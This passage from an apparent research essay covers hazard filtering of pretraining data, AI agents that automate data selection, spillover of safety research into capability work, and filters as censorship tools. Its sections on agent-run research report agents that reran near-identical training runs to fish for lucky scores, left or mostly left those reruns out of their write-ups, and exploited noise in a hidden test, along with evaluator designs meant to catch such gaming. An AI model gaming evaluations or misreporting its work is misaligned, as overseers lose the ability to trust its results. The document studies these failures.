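Attribution scores are estimates, so researchers have to check them by retraining, and the results again vary with the random seed. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a study of how harmful advice in fine-tuning data makes a model misbehave more widely, reports 12 runs for each filtering experiment, combining four sets of starting parameters with three data orders. The researchers removed either the most or the least influential examples, and compared attribution with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and answers. WildGuard labelled the misaligned examples unsafe, as expected, but its probabilities also gave a lot of information about which were worse. Attribution may therefore not be worth the computation where a good classifier exists.

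Computing influence from gradients takes a lot of compute at pretraining scale, because computing a document's gradient takes about as much work as training on it. A learned data-influence model avoids most of that work. The team measures influence on a sample of documents, for instance by training a copy of the model on one document for one step and recording how the target loss changes. It then trains a small model to predict the measured influence from a document's text, and uses that model to score the rest of the corpus. FineWeb-Edu follows the same recipe, except that its small model predicts Llama's grades instead of measured effects.

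With one score for each goal, $s_R$ and $s_F$, the combined objective becomes a rule for single documents: delete $z$ if

$$s_F(z)>\lambda\,s_R(z)$$

Suppose the influenza lecture has $s_F=3$ and $s_R=2$ in comparable units. The team deletes it at $\lambda=1$ but keeps it at $\lambda=2$. When $\lambda$ is very large, the rule deletes only documents with a negative $s_R$, which is ordinary quality filtering. So a hazard team that computes both scores to protect its floor also ranks the corpus for capability.

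Influence scores estimate the effect of a small change to the training data while the rest stays in place. If ten pages contain the same dangerous fact, deleting any one of them changes very little, so all ten may score low and stay in the data. This weakness matters less for selection, where a team would at worst miss some useful pages or keep a few redundant ones. A classifier that recognises the subject would flag all ten pages, which is probably a good reason to keep a classifier in a hazard pipeline even if influence scores come to need little compute.

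### What scaling studies of hazard filters would add

O'Brien's group lacked the resources to study model size. Such a study would require training filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes and fitting curves to both $F$ and $R$. It would show whether the gap in forbidden ability grows or closes as models get larger, how small the models can be while still giving the correct ranking of hazard filters, and how many seeds and which measures are needed to see the effect.

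The last two findings would interest anyone running proxy experiments, but they would add little to what is already public, because Magnusson and colleagues released all their models and Chen, Murray and colleagues published their tests of proxy size. The $F$ curve measures how well models of different sizes learn a subject from scraps of text, which would be useful almost only for safety. The $R$ curve might be a little more useful to a capability team, since it would show how much worse models of each size do without a body of biology text.

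Proxy experiments would leave some questions open even for the safety team. They usually test models straight after pretraining, because putting every candidate through the later stages would cost far too much, as Microsoft AI notes. Kimi K3.1 Pro gained most of its hacking ability in further training, so a curve fitted to freshly pretrained models could have missed that gain. The experiments would also miss a trend that reverses in models larger than the largest one in the study.

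How much such a study teaches about data selection depends on what it varies. If the filter and the replacement text stay fixed, each larger model only makes the same row of the table more precise. If the team also compares different deletions and replacements at each size, it adds rows, and the study becomes a mixture experiment that also tests for hazard. A team that wanted to limit spillover could scale up one filter and publish the full $F$ curve, but state only that $R$ stayed above the floor. Outsiders could not then check whether the filter had weakened the model's knowledge of biology.

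## What AI agents do when they run data-selection research

Most proxy experiments repeat a short cycle of choosing some text, training a small model on it, checking the score, and choosing again. An AI agent is a language model that writes code, runs it, and acts on the results over many steps, so it can repeat this cycle on its own. In 2026 several groups had agents do this to find training data that makes models more capable.

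### From training code to training data

The idea came from work on training code. Researcher Andrej Karpathy's NanoChat, a small open training setup, has a public leaderboard for the fastest training to GPT-2's level. Karpathy also released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the training code, runs a short training and keeps the edit if the result improves. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) describes a run of about two days in which the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which Karpathy had not found by hand. Together, these changes cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%.

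Those agents did not change the training text. But Meng and colleagues point out that replacing FineWeb-Edu with ClimbMix, a corpus from Nvidia, had cut NanoChat's training time by 27%. NanoChat used only about the first 2% of ClimbMix, so they built a system called AutoData to test whether an agent could pick a better 2%.

### AutoData step by step

AutoData's agent started from ClimbMix, a pool of 400 billion tokens in 553 million documents. Nvidia had already selected it from Common Crawl by grouping similar documents, scoring the groups and changing their proportions, so little obvious rubbish was left.

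The agent does not read the documents. It works from a table with one row per document and these columns:

- the length, and the share of word sequences that are distinct, which is low in repetitive text
- one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as a list of questions or an advertisement
- how well a small language model predicts the text
- for a small part of the pool, a larger model's counts of factual errors, reasoning steps and invalid reasoning steps

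Each round of the search goes like this:

1. The agent reads a summary of earlier attempts and their scores, and writes a new selection program.
2. The program picks 14.4 million documents, about 2.6% of the pool.
3. The system draws 880,000 of these at random and trains four models of 125 million parameters on them. The four differ only in their random seed, and each takes about ten minutes on one H100 chip.
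4. The system averages the four scores and returns the result to the agent.
5. The agent revises its program or tries another approach.

Meng and colleagues ran separate searches for two scores. One was the loss on a held-out piece of ClimbMix. The other was CORE, the 22-test average that the DCLM team used, here on a scale from 0 to 1. They used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 as agents and collected 1,200 programs. Each program took four ten-minute runs, so the searches used about 800 H100 hours in total. That is around 1% of what the FineWeb ablations used, because the runs were much smaller.

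### A recipe that GPT-5.5 found

The best program for held-out loss came from GPT-5.5 in its 93rd round. It fills a third of the places with documents chosen at random. For each remaining place it draws three candidates and scores them:

$$s=d+p\cdot\frac{d+1}{2}-|\ell|-|r|$$

Here $d$ measures how varied the wording is and $p$ how predictable the text is. The last two terms penalise documents whose length ($\ell$) or number of characters per token ($r$) is far from average. The program maps all four measures into the range from −1 to 1.

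The second term multiplies predictability, $p$, by $(d+1)/2$, so it counts almost fully when the wording is varied and hardly at all when it is repetitive. This adjustment is useful because predictable text is usually fluent, but a cookie notice pasted twenty times is predictable too.

Suppose the three candidates all have average length and density. A clear article has $d=0.4$ and $p=0.5$, so it scores 0.75. The repeated cookie notice has $d=-0.8$ and $p=0.9$ and scores −0.71. A page of garbled text has $d=0.7$ and $p=-0.9$ and scores −0.07. The program then adds random noise to each score and picks the highest. The noise is of a kind that makes each candidate's chance of being picked proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is its score. The article is therefore picked 60% of the time, the garbled page 26% and the cookie notice 14%. If $p$ had always counted in full, the cookie notice would have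 been picked 25% of the time.

Before adding the noise, the program subtracts up to half of the average score for the document's topic and format. Without this step, whole categories could shrink because their pages tend to be short or repetitive.

None of these components is new. Wettig and colleagues, for example, sampled documents by the same exponential rule in 2024. The agent's contribution was to combine them, in a program that a person could read in a few minutes.

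The other agents' best programs stayed even closer to random selection. Gemini's made 85% of its selections at random. Claude's kept every combination of topic, format and length at its natural share, and marked down only very short documents and those that looked like spam. The scoring method probably explains this. The programs were scored on held-out text that was a random sample of ClimbMix, so another random sample of ClimbMix is very good training data for that test, and any strong filter makes the training text less like the test text.

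### How large the gains were

Meng and colleagues took the best program from each kind of search and trained three models on its selection at each of five sizes. The table shows three of the sizes. Loss is in bits per byte of text, and lower is better.

| How the text was selected | Loss, 125 million parameters | Loss, 897 million | Loss, 1.3 billion | CORE, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.9484 | 0.7346 | 0.7055 | 0.261 |
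| AutoData, searching on loss | 0.9475 | 0.7349 | 0.7065 | 0.265 |
| AutoData, searching on CORE | 0.9529 | 0.7334 | 0.7064 | 0.273 |
| RegMix | 0.9550 | 0.7401 | 0.7124 | 0.257 |
| Middle range of perplexity | 0.9605 | 0.7545 | 0.7267 | 0.254 |
| DCLM classifier | 0.9954 | 0.7766 | 0.7499 | 0.247 |

At the smallest size, the program that GPT-5.5 found lowered the loss by 0.0009. That is several times the variation between seeds, so the gain is probably real, but it is tiny. Moving up to the next model size took about seven times as much compute and lowered the loss by 0.10. At that rate, about 2% more compute would lower the loss as much as the program did.

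At 1.3 billion parameters, both programs had slightly worse loss than random choice, by about as much as the random runs varied among themselves. The CORE score rose from 0.261 with random choice to 0.273 with AutoData. The standard deviations were 0.006 and 0.013, respectively, so with three runs each, the difference of 0.012 has a standard error of about 0.008. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their CORE gains are not statistically significant.

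They also report that AutoData beat every other method on loss at the four smaller sizes, but this holds only if the better of its two programs is counted at each size. The program found by searching on loss had the lowest loss at the two smallest sizes, and the one found by searching on CORE had the lowest at the next two. A developer who had to choose one program before training the large model would not have known which to pick.

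The human-designed methods did worse than random choice on loss at all five sizes, partly because the held-out text favours random sampling. Another reason is that the DCLM classifier was built to clean up raw web text, and Nvidia had already done most of that cleaning. The agents beat the human designs largely because they changed less.

It is also unclear which columns of the table mattered. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 searched with different subsets of the columns, using only the part of the pool where all of them were filled in. Its best programs beat random choice by 1.7 to 2.1 standard deviations. If each program's score varied by that same standard deviation, the best of 100 equally good programs would be expected to score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average by luck alone. The small lead of the search that used counts of errors and reasoning steps may therefore be due to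 chance.

### Curation-Bench

AutoData gave its agents a ready-made table and a narrow task. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead gave ordinary coding agents a terminal and let them choose their own approach. Their benchmark, Curation-Bench, fixes the model, training procedure and tests, so only the data can change. It also checks every submitted dataset for overlap with the test questions before training starts.

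In the main task, the agent had to choose 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. This is very different from selecting web text for pretraining. The agent had ten rounds, and its score was its best single-round average across eight tests.

| How the 10,000 examples were selected | Average score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.8 |
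| At random | 31.9 |
| At random, best of ten tries | 32.5 |
| ICONS and ARDS, two published methods | 33.3 and 33.2 |
| LESS, a published method based on influence | 33.6 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 |
| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 |

The best agent matched the published methods within ten rounds. Its lead over random choice is smaller in a fair comparison, where random choice also gets ten tries and keeps the best, scoring 32.5. The agent's ten rounds used about as much computing as LESS, a published method it matched, which estimates how much each example would help on the tests. The agents could also move to a new task without being redesigned. In a smaller experiment on pretraining a model that matches images with captions, Claude Code scored 0.166, compared with 0.147 for the best published filter.

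The agents were very reliable at routine work. Fewer than ten of more than 500 rounds crashed because of an agent's error. The agents were worse at coming up with ideas. In one session that Kang and colleagues print in full, Claude balanced the sources in round 1, tried favouring long answers in round 2, and spent the other eight rounds adjusting how many examples came from each source. The score rose from 33.06 to 33.74, but some of this apparent progress was probably luck, because several of the steps were smaller than 0.3, the standard deviation of random selection.

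Kang and colleagues then tried to get the agent to search more widely. When they gave it a list of possible strategies, it tried new kinds of policy in 43% of rounds instead of 27%, but its best score stayed at 34.0. Letting it consult research papers didn't help either. Requiring it to justify each change with evidence from earlier runs lowered the average to 32.9.

The only rule that helped was a stricter one, which required the agent in every round to choose an earlier method, explain why it applied, adapt it and turn it into code. The average rose only to 34.0, and the three sessions varied a lot, but the best session reached 34.9. That beat the published methods even when they selected ten times as many examples. The winning policy combined earlier ideas. It kept examples on which the model had a high loss but dropped those with the very highest, which were likely to be noise. Holdout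 loss has the same aim.

Longer searches also raised average scores, which were still rising at 50 rounds. A developer who has run out of good data can therefore use spare computing power to run agents that search for better ways to use the data they already have.

### What agents don't yet discover

Choosing data by a fixed score suits agents because every attempt gets a number. Research that must produce a new method or settle an open question is harder for them.

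*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of the first kind, in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique for finished models. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, published too late for either agent to have seen it. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for the extra time it took to train. Fable 5's technique produced no real gain. Newer models that had probably seen the paper did better but still fell short of the original method, so part of the difficulty was in carrying out a known idea.

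Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested whether agents could answer open questions. Claude Opus 4.8 was given the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when tabular data has changed, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

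The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help, but they lacked judgment. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. When automated reviewers criticised the foundations of the work, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. The human reviewers knew they were grading an AI's version of their own project, which may have made them harsher, but a second run with another model failed in much the same ways.

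Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that these agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The difference from Epoch AI's test may lie in the goal, since it is easier to improve a single number by luck than to get a favourable review that way. The research group Arcadia Impact saw both kinds of behaviour in its own agent-run safety research. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that one agent decided its hidden test score was mostly noise, then submitted more than ten near-copies of the same configuration to take advantage of the noise. In the group's most successful run, the test turned out to be far too easy. The agents noticed, built harder tests, and did useful work with them.

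### Replacing the score with a hazard measure

An agent that searches for a hazard filter could use nearly the whole of AutoData. The table goes through the system part by part.

| Part | In AutoData | In a search for a hazard filter |
|---|---|---|
| Feature store | Length, variety, topic, format, predictability | The same columns, plus a hazard label |
| Search code | The agent writes, tests and revises selection programs | Unchanged |
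| Runner | Builds each dataset and trains four small models on it | Unchanged, though the models may need to be larger |
| Evaluator | Loss on ClimbMix, or CORE | A hazard score to push down, with a floor under general ability |
| Logs | Every program with its scores | Unchanged |

In the notation used for small training runs, the search is now for the lowest $F$ that keeps $R$ above $R_0$. A team could fill the label column with scores from a classifier like the one Chen and colleagues trained to recognise weapons text. Existing systems can handle several scores at once. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), an agent searches a public repository for fine-tuning data, trains a model on it, and receives a separate score for each subject. It then writes new selection principles and decides which of its earlier models to train next. A hazard score could be included alongside the subject scores, with its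 sign reversed.

Attribution tools can also be repurposed by changing only their target. *Bergson* (2026) presents a general library for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data. In one demonstration, the researchers trained a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* on papers about topics close to biological weapons, then scored tokens by how much they had improved its answers to WMDP's biology questions. Removing tokens according to these scores raised the model's loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing tokens at random.

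The agents' findings so far transfer less well than the machinery. The influenza lecture from earlier has a hazard score of 0.7. If it scores 0.75 in GPT-5.5's recipe and competes with two ordinary pages that score 0, it is selected 51% of the time. If the agent adds a penalty of five times the hazard score, the lecture's score drops to −2.75 and it is selected 3% of the time.

But the penalty affects only selection by score. The recipe picks a third of its 14.4 million documents at random, so if 0.5% of the pool is hazardous, that third will include about 24,000 hazardous documents however good the penalty is. Random selection helps preserve variety when the goal is capability, but a recipe meant to exclude hazardous text would have to screen those documents first or give up the random share.

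The runner would also need to change, because models this small would almost certainly score near chance on WMDP. The evaluator could measure their loss on hazardous papers instead, as Rathi and Radford did for medicine with models half that size. Otherwise the team would need much longer runs in every round.

Writing a good evaluator is the hardest part, because an agent will exploit any gap in what the score covers. For example, it could lower a WMDP score by dropping web pages with multiple-choice quizzes, which would make the model worse at the format without removing any dangerous knowledge. A second, hidden test in another format would catch that. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, calls a good result on such a knowledge test a weak check, since it doesn't measure what an agent with tools can do.

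Luck is a particular problem when models score near chance. A model that guesses on the 868 WMDP biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues kept has an expected score of 25%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If an agent tries 200 filters that all leave the model guessing, the luckiest will score about 21% and appear to be the best by a wide margin. An agent rewarded for each new low would have an incentive to keep resubmitting the same filter. Treating every score below 25% as 25% would remove that incentive, and rerunning the best filters with new seeds would help distinguish them.

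A hazard search differs from a capability search in the decisions that need human judgment: what counts as hazardous, what the model should still know, and whether the test reflects a real danger. Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that agents are weakest at these decisions. They are strongest at building datasets, launching runs and keeping records, which both searches require. The logs would also record every candidate filter's effect on general ability.

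### The closest published work

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have had agents search for a hazard filter on their own. Agents do help with such research. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports using language models to write and debug code, draw the figures and check the results against the data, but people still chose the filters and designed the experiments.

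Agents have run other kinds of safety research from start to finish. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents worked on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision and outperformed human researchers.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) is the closest work to a search for hazard filters. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Hazardous knowledge was not one of the ten, and the agents retrained finished models instead of filtering pretraining text. But the goal, as in hazard filtering, was to improve a safety score without losing general ability.

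Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any result, then trained a small model for about half an hour. For each of three to five safety tests, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

$$c=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

The evaluator then combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test fails to improve. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 0% of the gaps scores 0, although its ordinary average is 33%. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction following.

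On all ten problems, the top method also improved performance on a test that the agents had never been told about. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the best agent method beat the best human idea. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that this comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the best agent method was picked from about 150 attempts. Model use cost roughly $4 an hour per agent, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

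Several of these safeguards would suit a hazard search. The hidden test makes it harder for an agent to score well by exploiting a quirk of the visible tests, and the early write-up stops it from inventing a reason for a lucky result. The agents learned only whether a method passed the general-ability check, so they had no reason to improve that ability.

### Restrictions on Fable

If the two kinds of search look so alike, an AI company that wants its agents to help with safety research but not speed up AI development has trouble telling them apart. Anthropic's Fable models have limits on some AI research work, which O'Brien has described running into. The limits allowed Fable to organise and monitor his training runs but flagged ambitious infrastructure work, especially the analysis of profiling traces, which are detailed timing records of a graphics chip's operations during training.

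When that happens, O'Brien has to use Opus, a weaker model, instead. He didn't yet know how much this would matter, but said it was the first time such restrictions might materially affect his safety research. Large pretraining experiments are expensive, so a safety team with a small budget has good reason to want them to run faster.

One researcher's experience is weak evidence of exactly where Anthropic has set its limits, but in his case the restriction seems to have depended on the task and not on its purpose. Restricting work that makes training faster is sensible, because faster training helps every later run. A search like AutoData doesn't require that work. Its agents write short selection programs and start ordinary training runs, and O'Brien had no trouble getting Fable to manage runs of that sort. If the limits apply the same way to everyone, they would slow some costly safety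 experiments while leaving agents free to search for better training data.

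## How much capability knowledge hazard-filtering research yields

A hazard-filtering project produces labels, classifiers, scoring methods, records of training runs, scaling results and software. Some of these would be much more useful than others to a team building stronger models. Nobody seems to have measured how much they would help in total. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a forum post from around the time of GPT-2, proposed that one to four people spend up to two years studying the wider question of how safety research affects capabilities, because its author knew of no systematic attempt. A rough estimate can at least show which outputs matter and which assumptions most affect the result.

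### Three factors

For each output $i$, let $v_i$ be its value to a capability team that doesn't have it, $n_i$ the chance that the large laboratories lack it, and $r_i$ the chance that it reaches a capability team. The expected spillover is

$$S=\sum_i v_i\,n_i\,r_i$$

Value is measured in points, where 100 points is everything people would learn from a project of the same size that aimed only to select data for capability. If a finding is worth 10 points, and there is a 20% chance that laboratories lack it and a 50% chance that it reaches a capability team, it adds 1 point (10 × 0.2 × 0.5).

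Hazard labels probably add little capability knowledge, because labels of every kind have become cheap. *MuRating* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's judgments on the educational value of 300,000 pairs of documents cost $9,740, or about three cents a pair. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes small models that label a page for 18 properties at once, including educational value, depth of reasoning and content safety. The models labelled about 500 million documents in roughly three and a half hours on 3,936 Nvidia A100 chips, and the team has released labels for more than three billion documents, free for commercial use. Hazardous text is a little harder to label. Some commercial models refused to process problematic pages, so the team labelled a few by hand.

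The same work suggests that a trained classifier is worth little more than its labels, since Idahl and colleagues trained each of their models within a few hours on four H100 chips. Scoring methods are worth more but are rarely new, because most came from capability research.

Run logs contain much that papers usually leave out, especially about failures. In Curation-Bench, Kang and colleagues save the selection script, the list of chosen examples, the training output, the scores and the agent's notes for every attempt. A hazard-filtering project's logs would also record how each deletion affected general ability, which is the by-product a capability team would want most.

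Agent software is useful for both purposes, but much of it is public or soon will be. Curation-Bench is already available, and Meng and colleagues have promised to release AutoData's code.

### A university group publishes a biology filter

Suppose a university group removes text on weapons-relevant biology from a public corpus, trains a few models to test the filter, and publishes nearly everything. The numbers below are illustrative guesses.

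| Output | Value | Chance laboratories lack it | Chance it reaches a capability team | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard labels | 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Trained classifier | 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Scoring method | 10 | 10% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Run logs | 10 | 40% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Scaling results | 5 | 20% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Agent software | 4 | 10% | 50% | 0.2 |
| **Total** | 33 | | | **4.8** |

The logs contribute the most to capability because they show which harmless text best replaces the deleted biology text. But they score only 2 points, since a large lab has probably run similar comparisons and a busy capability team may never read a safety group's logs.

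The total depends most on whether the scoring method is new. If the group invented a method and there was a 90% chance that laboratories lacked it, that row would rise from 0.8 to 7.2 points and the total to 11.2. An academic group that applies known methods to a new hazard therefore adds little capability knowledge, but one good general idea could add more than everything else it publishes.

### A laboratory runs agents on its own corpus

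As another illustration, suppose an AI company has agents test 1,200 hazard filters on its private training text, about the number of programs the AutoData searches produced.

| Output | Value | Chance the laboratory lacks it | Chance it reaches the capability team | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard labels | 2 | 50% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Trained classifier | 2 | 50% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Scoring method | 10 | 10% | 90% | 0.9 |
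| Run logs | 20 | 60% | 80% | 9.6 |
| Scaling results | 5 | 20% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Agent software | 15 | 20% | 90% | 2.7 |
| **Total** | 54 | | | **15.9** |

The laboratory's total of 15.9 is about 3.3 times the university's 4.8. Even a project aimed purely at capability would score below 100, because a laboratory would already know some of its findings and miss others. If all its findings had the same chances as the run logs, it would score 20 points at the university and 48 at the laboratory. By that standard, the hazard project yields about a quarter as much as a capability project at the university and a third as much at the laboratory. So most of the difference between the two totals comes from where the work happens, because the laboratory's logs describe text that nobody else has, and the people who could use them work in the same company.

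Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters:

| Assumption in the laboratory example | Range tried | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the run logs | 5 to 40 points | 8.7 to 25.5 |
| Chance the laboratory lacks what the logs contain | 20% to 90% | 9.5 to 20.7 |
| Chance the logs reach the capability team | 10% to 100% | 7.5 to 18.3 |
| Value of the agent software | 5 to 30 points | 14.1 to 18.6 |
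| Value of the hazard labels | 0 to 6 points | 15.0 to 17.7 |

The value of the logs matters most, and it depends on how the agents vary their filters. Suppose the flagged text falls into 50 groups and each of the 1,200 filters deletes a random half of them. About 600 runs then include any given group and 600 leave it out. If scores for general ability have a standard deviation of 0.4 points once the other groups are accounted for, the standard error of that group's effect is

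$$0.4\sqrt{\frac{1}{600}+\frac{1}{600}}\approx 0.023$$

With three runs on each side, it would be 0.33. Researchers could use the logs to measure very precisely how much each kind of text near the hazard helps or hurts the model, even though each run is noisy.

Agents don't usually search this way. In Curation-Bench they mostly made small adjustments to a policy they had already found, and a capability team would learn very little from a thousand near-copies of one filter. But a hazard team also has reason to prefer the random design, because it gives equally precise estimates of how much each group contributes to the hazard. Better hazard research could therefore move the logs' value for capability research towards the top of its range.

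Multiplying averages probably makes the totals too high, because laboratories are most likely to have already found the most valuable things. Suppose the logs' 20 points consist of one finding worth 18 points that the laboratory has a 40% chance of lacking, and another worth 2 points that it has an 80% chance of lacking. Before accounting for the chance that the findings reach the team, multiplying the 20 points by the average probability of 60% gives 12 points, while calculating each finding separately gives 8.8.

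### Reasons to expect less

Research on data quality began long before research on hazard filtering and has much more funding. Idahl and colleagues report that Olmo 3 matched a leading Chinese model of similar size with about a sixth of the training tokens, and that BeyondWeb, a method for rewriting web pages, made training 7.7 times faster. Companies that can save that much will study data selection without waiting for biosecurity research. Microsoft AI alone trained several thousand models to choose its data mixtures.

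The forum post also includes the argument that if one researcher doesn't publish a capability finding, someone else probably will within about six months. If a finding stays useful for three years, publishing it adds only six months of benefit, a sixth of its value, which reduces the two totals to 0.8 and 2.7 points. The post's author mostly agreed with this argument but suspected that researchers find it convincing partly because they want to carry on with their work. The argument is also harder to apply to a private corpus, where no outsider can make the same discovery. In that case, it depends on whether the company's own capability team would soon have run the same experiments.

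Most hazard findings also concern one field. Knowing which virology papers to keep doesn't help AI laboratories select data for programming or mathematics, which they care about more. AutoData's agents barely beat random selection when capability was their only goal, so agents with a different goal would presumably discover even less about selecting data for capability.

### Reasons to expect more

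Hazard filters sometimes improve general ability by accident. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few general benchmarks rose slightly after filtering, and Chen and colleagues found higher mathematics scores at some thresholds. Both results are weak, because the mathematics scores were noisy and, in both experiments, other text replaced what the filter removed, which could explain a gain. Even weak results are enough for a capability team, which can check them with a few runs of its own.

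The argument that the findings concern only one field is also getting weaker as researchers propose filtering other kinds of text. Chen and colleagues suggest removing AI research papers that describe how a model could deceive its developers or cheat on its training tasks. Rathi and Radford mention stories about misbehaving AI and text about the traps researchers set to test models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls more broadly for work on how the contents of pretraining data lead to a system's behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* includes the question of how much data, and of what quality, a model needs to learn a dangerous skill from harmless text, which is nearly the same question a capability team would ask about a useful skill.

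Improving a filter can also turn into ordinary work on data quality, because repairing the damage a filter does to a dataset requires finding out what made the dataset good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such damage among the difficulties of filtering, along with high costs and errors.

Some researchers already work on both safety and capability. Pratyush Maini, whose team includes staff of DatologyAI, a training-data company, led both *Safety Pretraining* and BeyondWeb in the same year. Both projects use language models to rewrite web pages, the first to make harmful pages safer and the second to make training faster. When one person works on both, a finding is almost certain to reach a capability team. But this overlap doesn't show that capability researchers learned anything from safety research, and the earlier history of these methods suggests that more knowledge passed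 from capability research to safety research.

The two sets of arguments mostly apply to different outputs. Quality research's head start is a good reason to expect little from published labels, classifiers and scoring methods. It is a much weaker reason to expect little from logs of a private corpus, because those findings are specific to the company's own text. The best argument for a low estimate there is that the agents' searches are narrow, but a hazard team could broaden them whenever it wanted better logs.

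### Judging safety research by its side effects

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure both how much a method improves safety and whether people could use it to raise general capabilities. They reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study future dangers, because many safety problems don't require it and many other people are advancing capabilities anyway.

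The second measurement is awkward for a team building a hazard filter. The team can easily check that the filtered model is no better at general tasks, but that doesn't test what the method could do elsewhere. To find out, the team would have to aim its scorer at a useful subject, keep the high-scoring pages instead of deleting them, and train a model on those pages. That would be a capability experiment, and if it succeeded, it would produce the finding the team hoped to avoid.

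The paper also includes a questionnaire for judging a project's effects. A hazard-filtering team could answer that its method reduces dangerous knowledge much more than it changes general ability. It would have more trouble with the questions about whether the work makes progress on tasks that usually belong to capability research, as data selection does, and whether it helps efficiency research, as run logs or search software might. No single answer is meant to be decisive.

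One of its worked examples, on adversarial training, shows where the questionnaire could miss spillover. Adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to fool by training it on deliberately altered pictures. The method lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, but later research found that a version of it improved language models. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention this improvement, which is what matters for a study of spillover, but they still leave the boxes for capability research unchecked, partly because it was not part of the original paper.

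Ren and colleagues replaced such judgments by measuring the correlation between safety scores and general capability. They treated a correlation below 40% as low, and found that about half the safety benchmarks were too strongly correlated with capability to be good evidence of safety progress. MT-Bench, which tests how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7%, although some laboratories treat these preferences as a measure of alignment.

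WMDP passes this test easily because its safety score falls as models improve. This also means that accuracy on its biology questions tracks general capability, even more closely than MT-Bench scores do. A team that filters hazardous text is therefore learning to control something that normally grows with general ability. That makes its success impressive as safety work, and for the same reason its methods might interest someone who wanted to raise a similar score.

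Ren and colleagues also describe "safety by association", in which people accept work as safety research because safety researchers did it, even if it would be an ordinary capability paper with a different framing and different authors. Holdout loss is fairly close to an example of this, since the formula was already a method for speeding up training. Using it to find weapons text is still safety work, but a proposal to improve the formula in general deserves the same scrutiny as any other capability project.

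### Filters as tools for censors

Hazard filters could be used for censorship as well as for capability work. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that methods for controlling what a model knows and says work equally well whoever chooses the target. A developer that can remove knowledge of nerve agents from a model can also remove knowledge of a massacre. They count this as misuse when it violates recognised human rights, such as access to information, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of everyone else.

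Filtering pretraining data requires access to the training pipeline, a great deal of computing power and considerable expertise, so only governments and large developers can do it. It affects a model more deeply than later controls such as a hidden instruction to the chatbot, which a developer can add or remove in minutes. A model that never read about an event can't describe it unless somebody supplies the information.

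The evidence comes mainly from China. According to press reports from 2024, Chinese AI companies began by filtering out politically problematic text and building lists of forbidden keywords, while the Communist Party's newspaper assembled a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Censorship can also affect a model without anyone filtering its training data. Western models give more censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, because the public text in that language has already passed through state censorship.

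The same three factors help here. The value to a censor could be high, but these reports are a year older than the main weapons-filtering studies, so censors already had the basic idea. They might lack precision. A keyword list that removes every page about a protest also removes a lot of ordinary history and geography, while a token filter could remove the text about the protest and leave most of the rest. Resistance to retraining would also help a censor, though probably less than it helps against weapons, because accounts of a political event are usually much easier to find abroad than expert papers on pathogens.

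Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, since unsafe models also hurt people. They recommend tests that detect missing information, disclosure to independent auditors, and enough competition that users can choose another model. They also consider the objection that a government could simply ban the models it dislikes. It could ban foreign models, but it would still need some way to control domestic ones.

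They also ask alignment researchers to think harder about the risks of their own work and discuss them more openly in their papers. That may take some effort, since an analysis they cite found that most impact statements at a major AI conference in 2020 were superficial and focused on benefits. Researchers could easily answer a questionnaire about capability side effects in the same way.

### Ways to limit spillover

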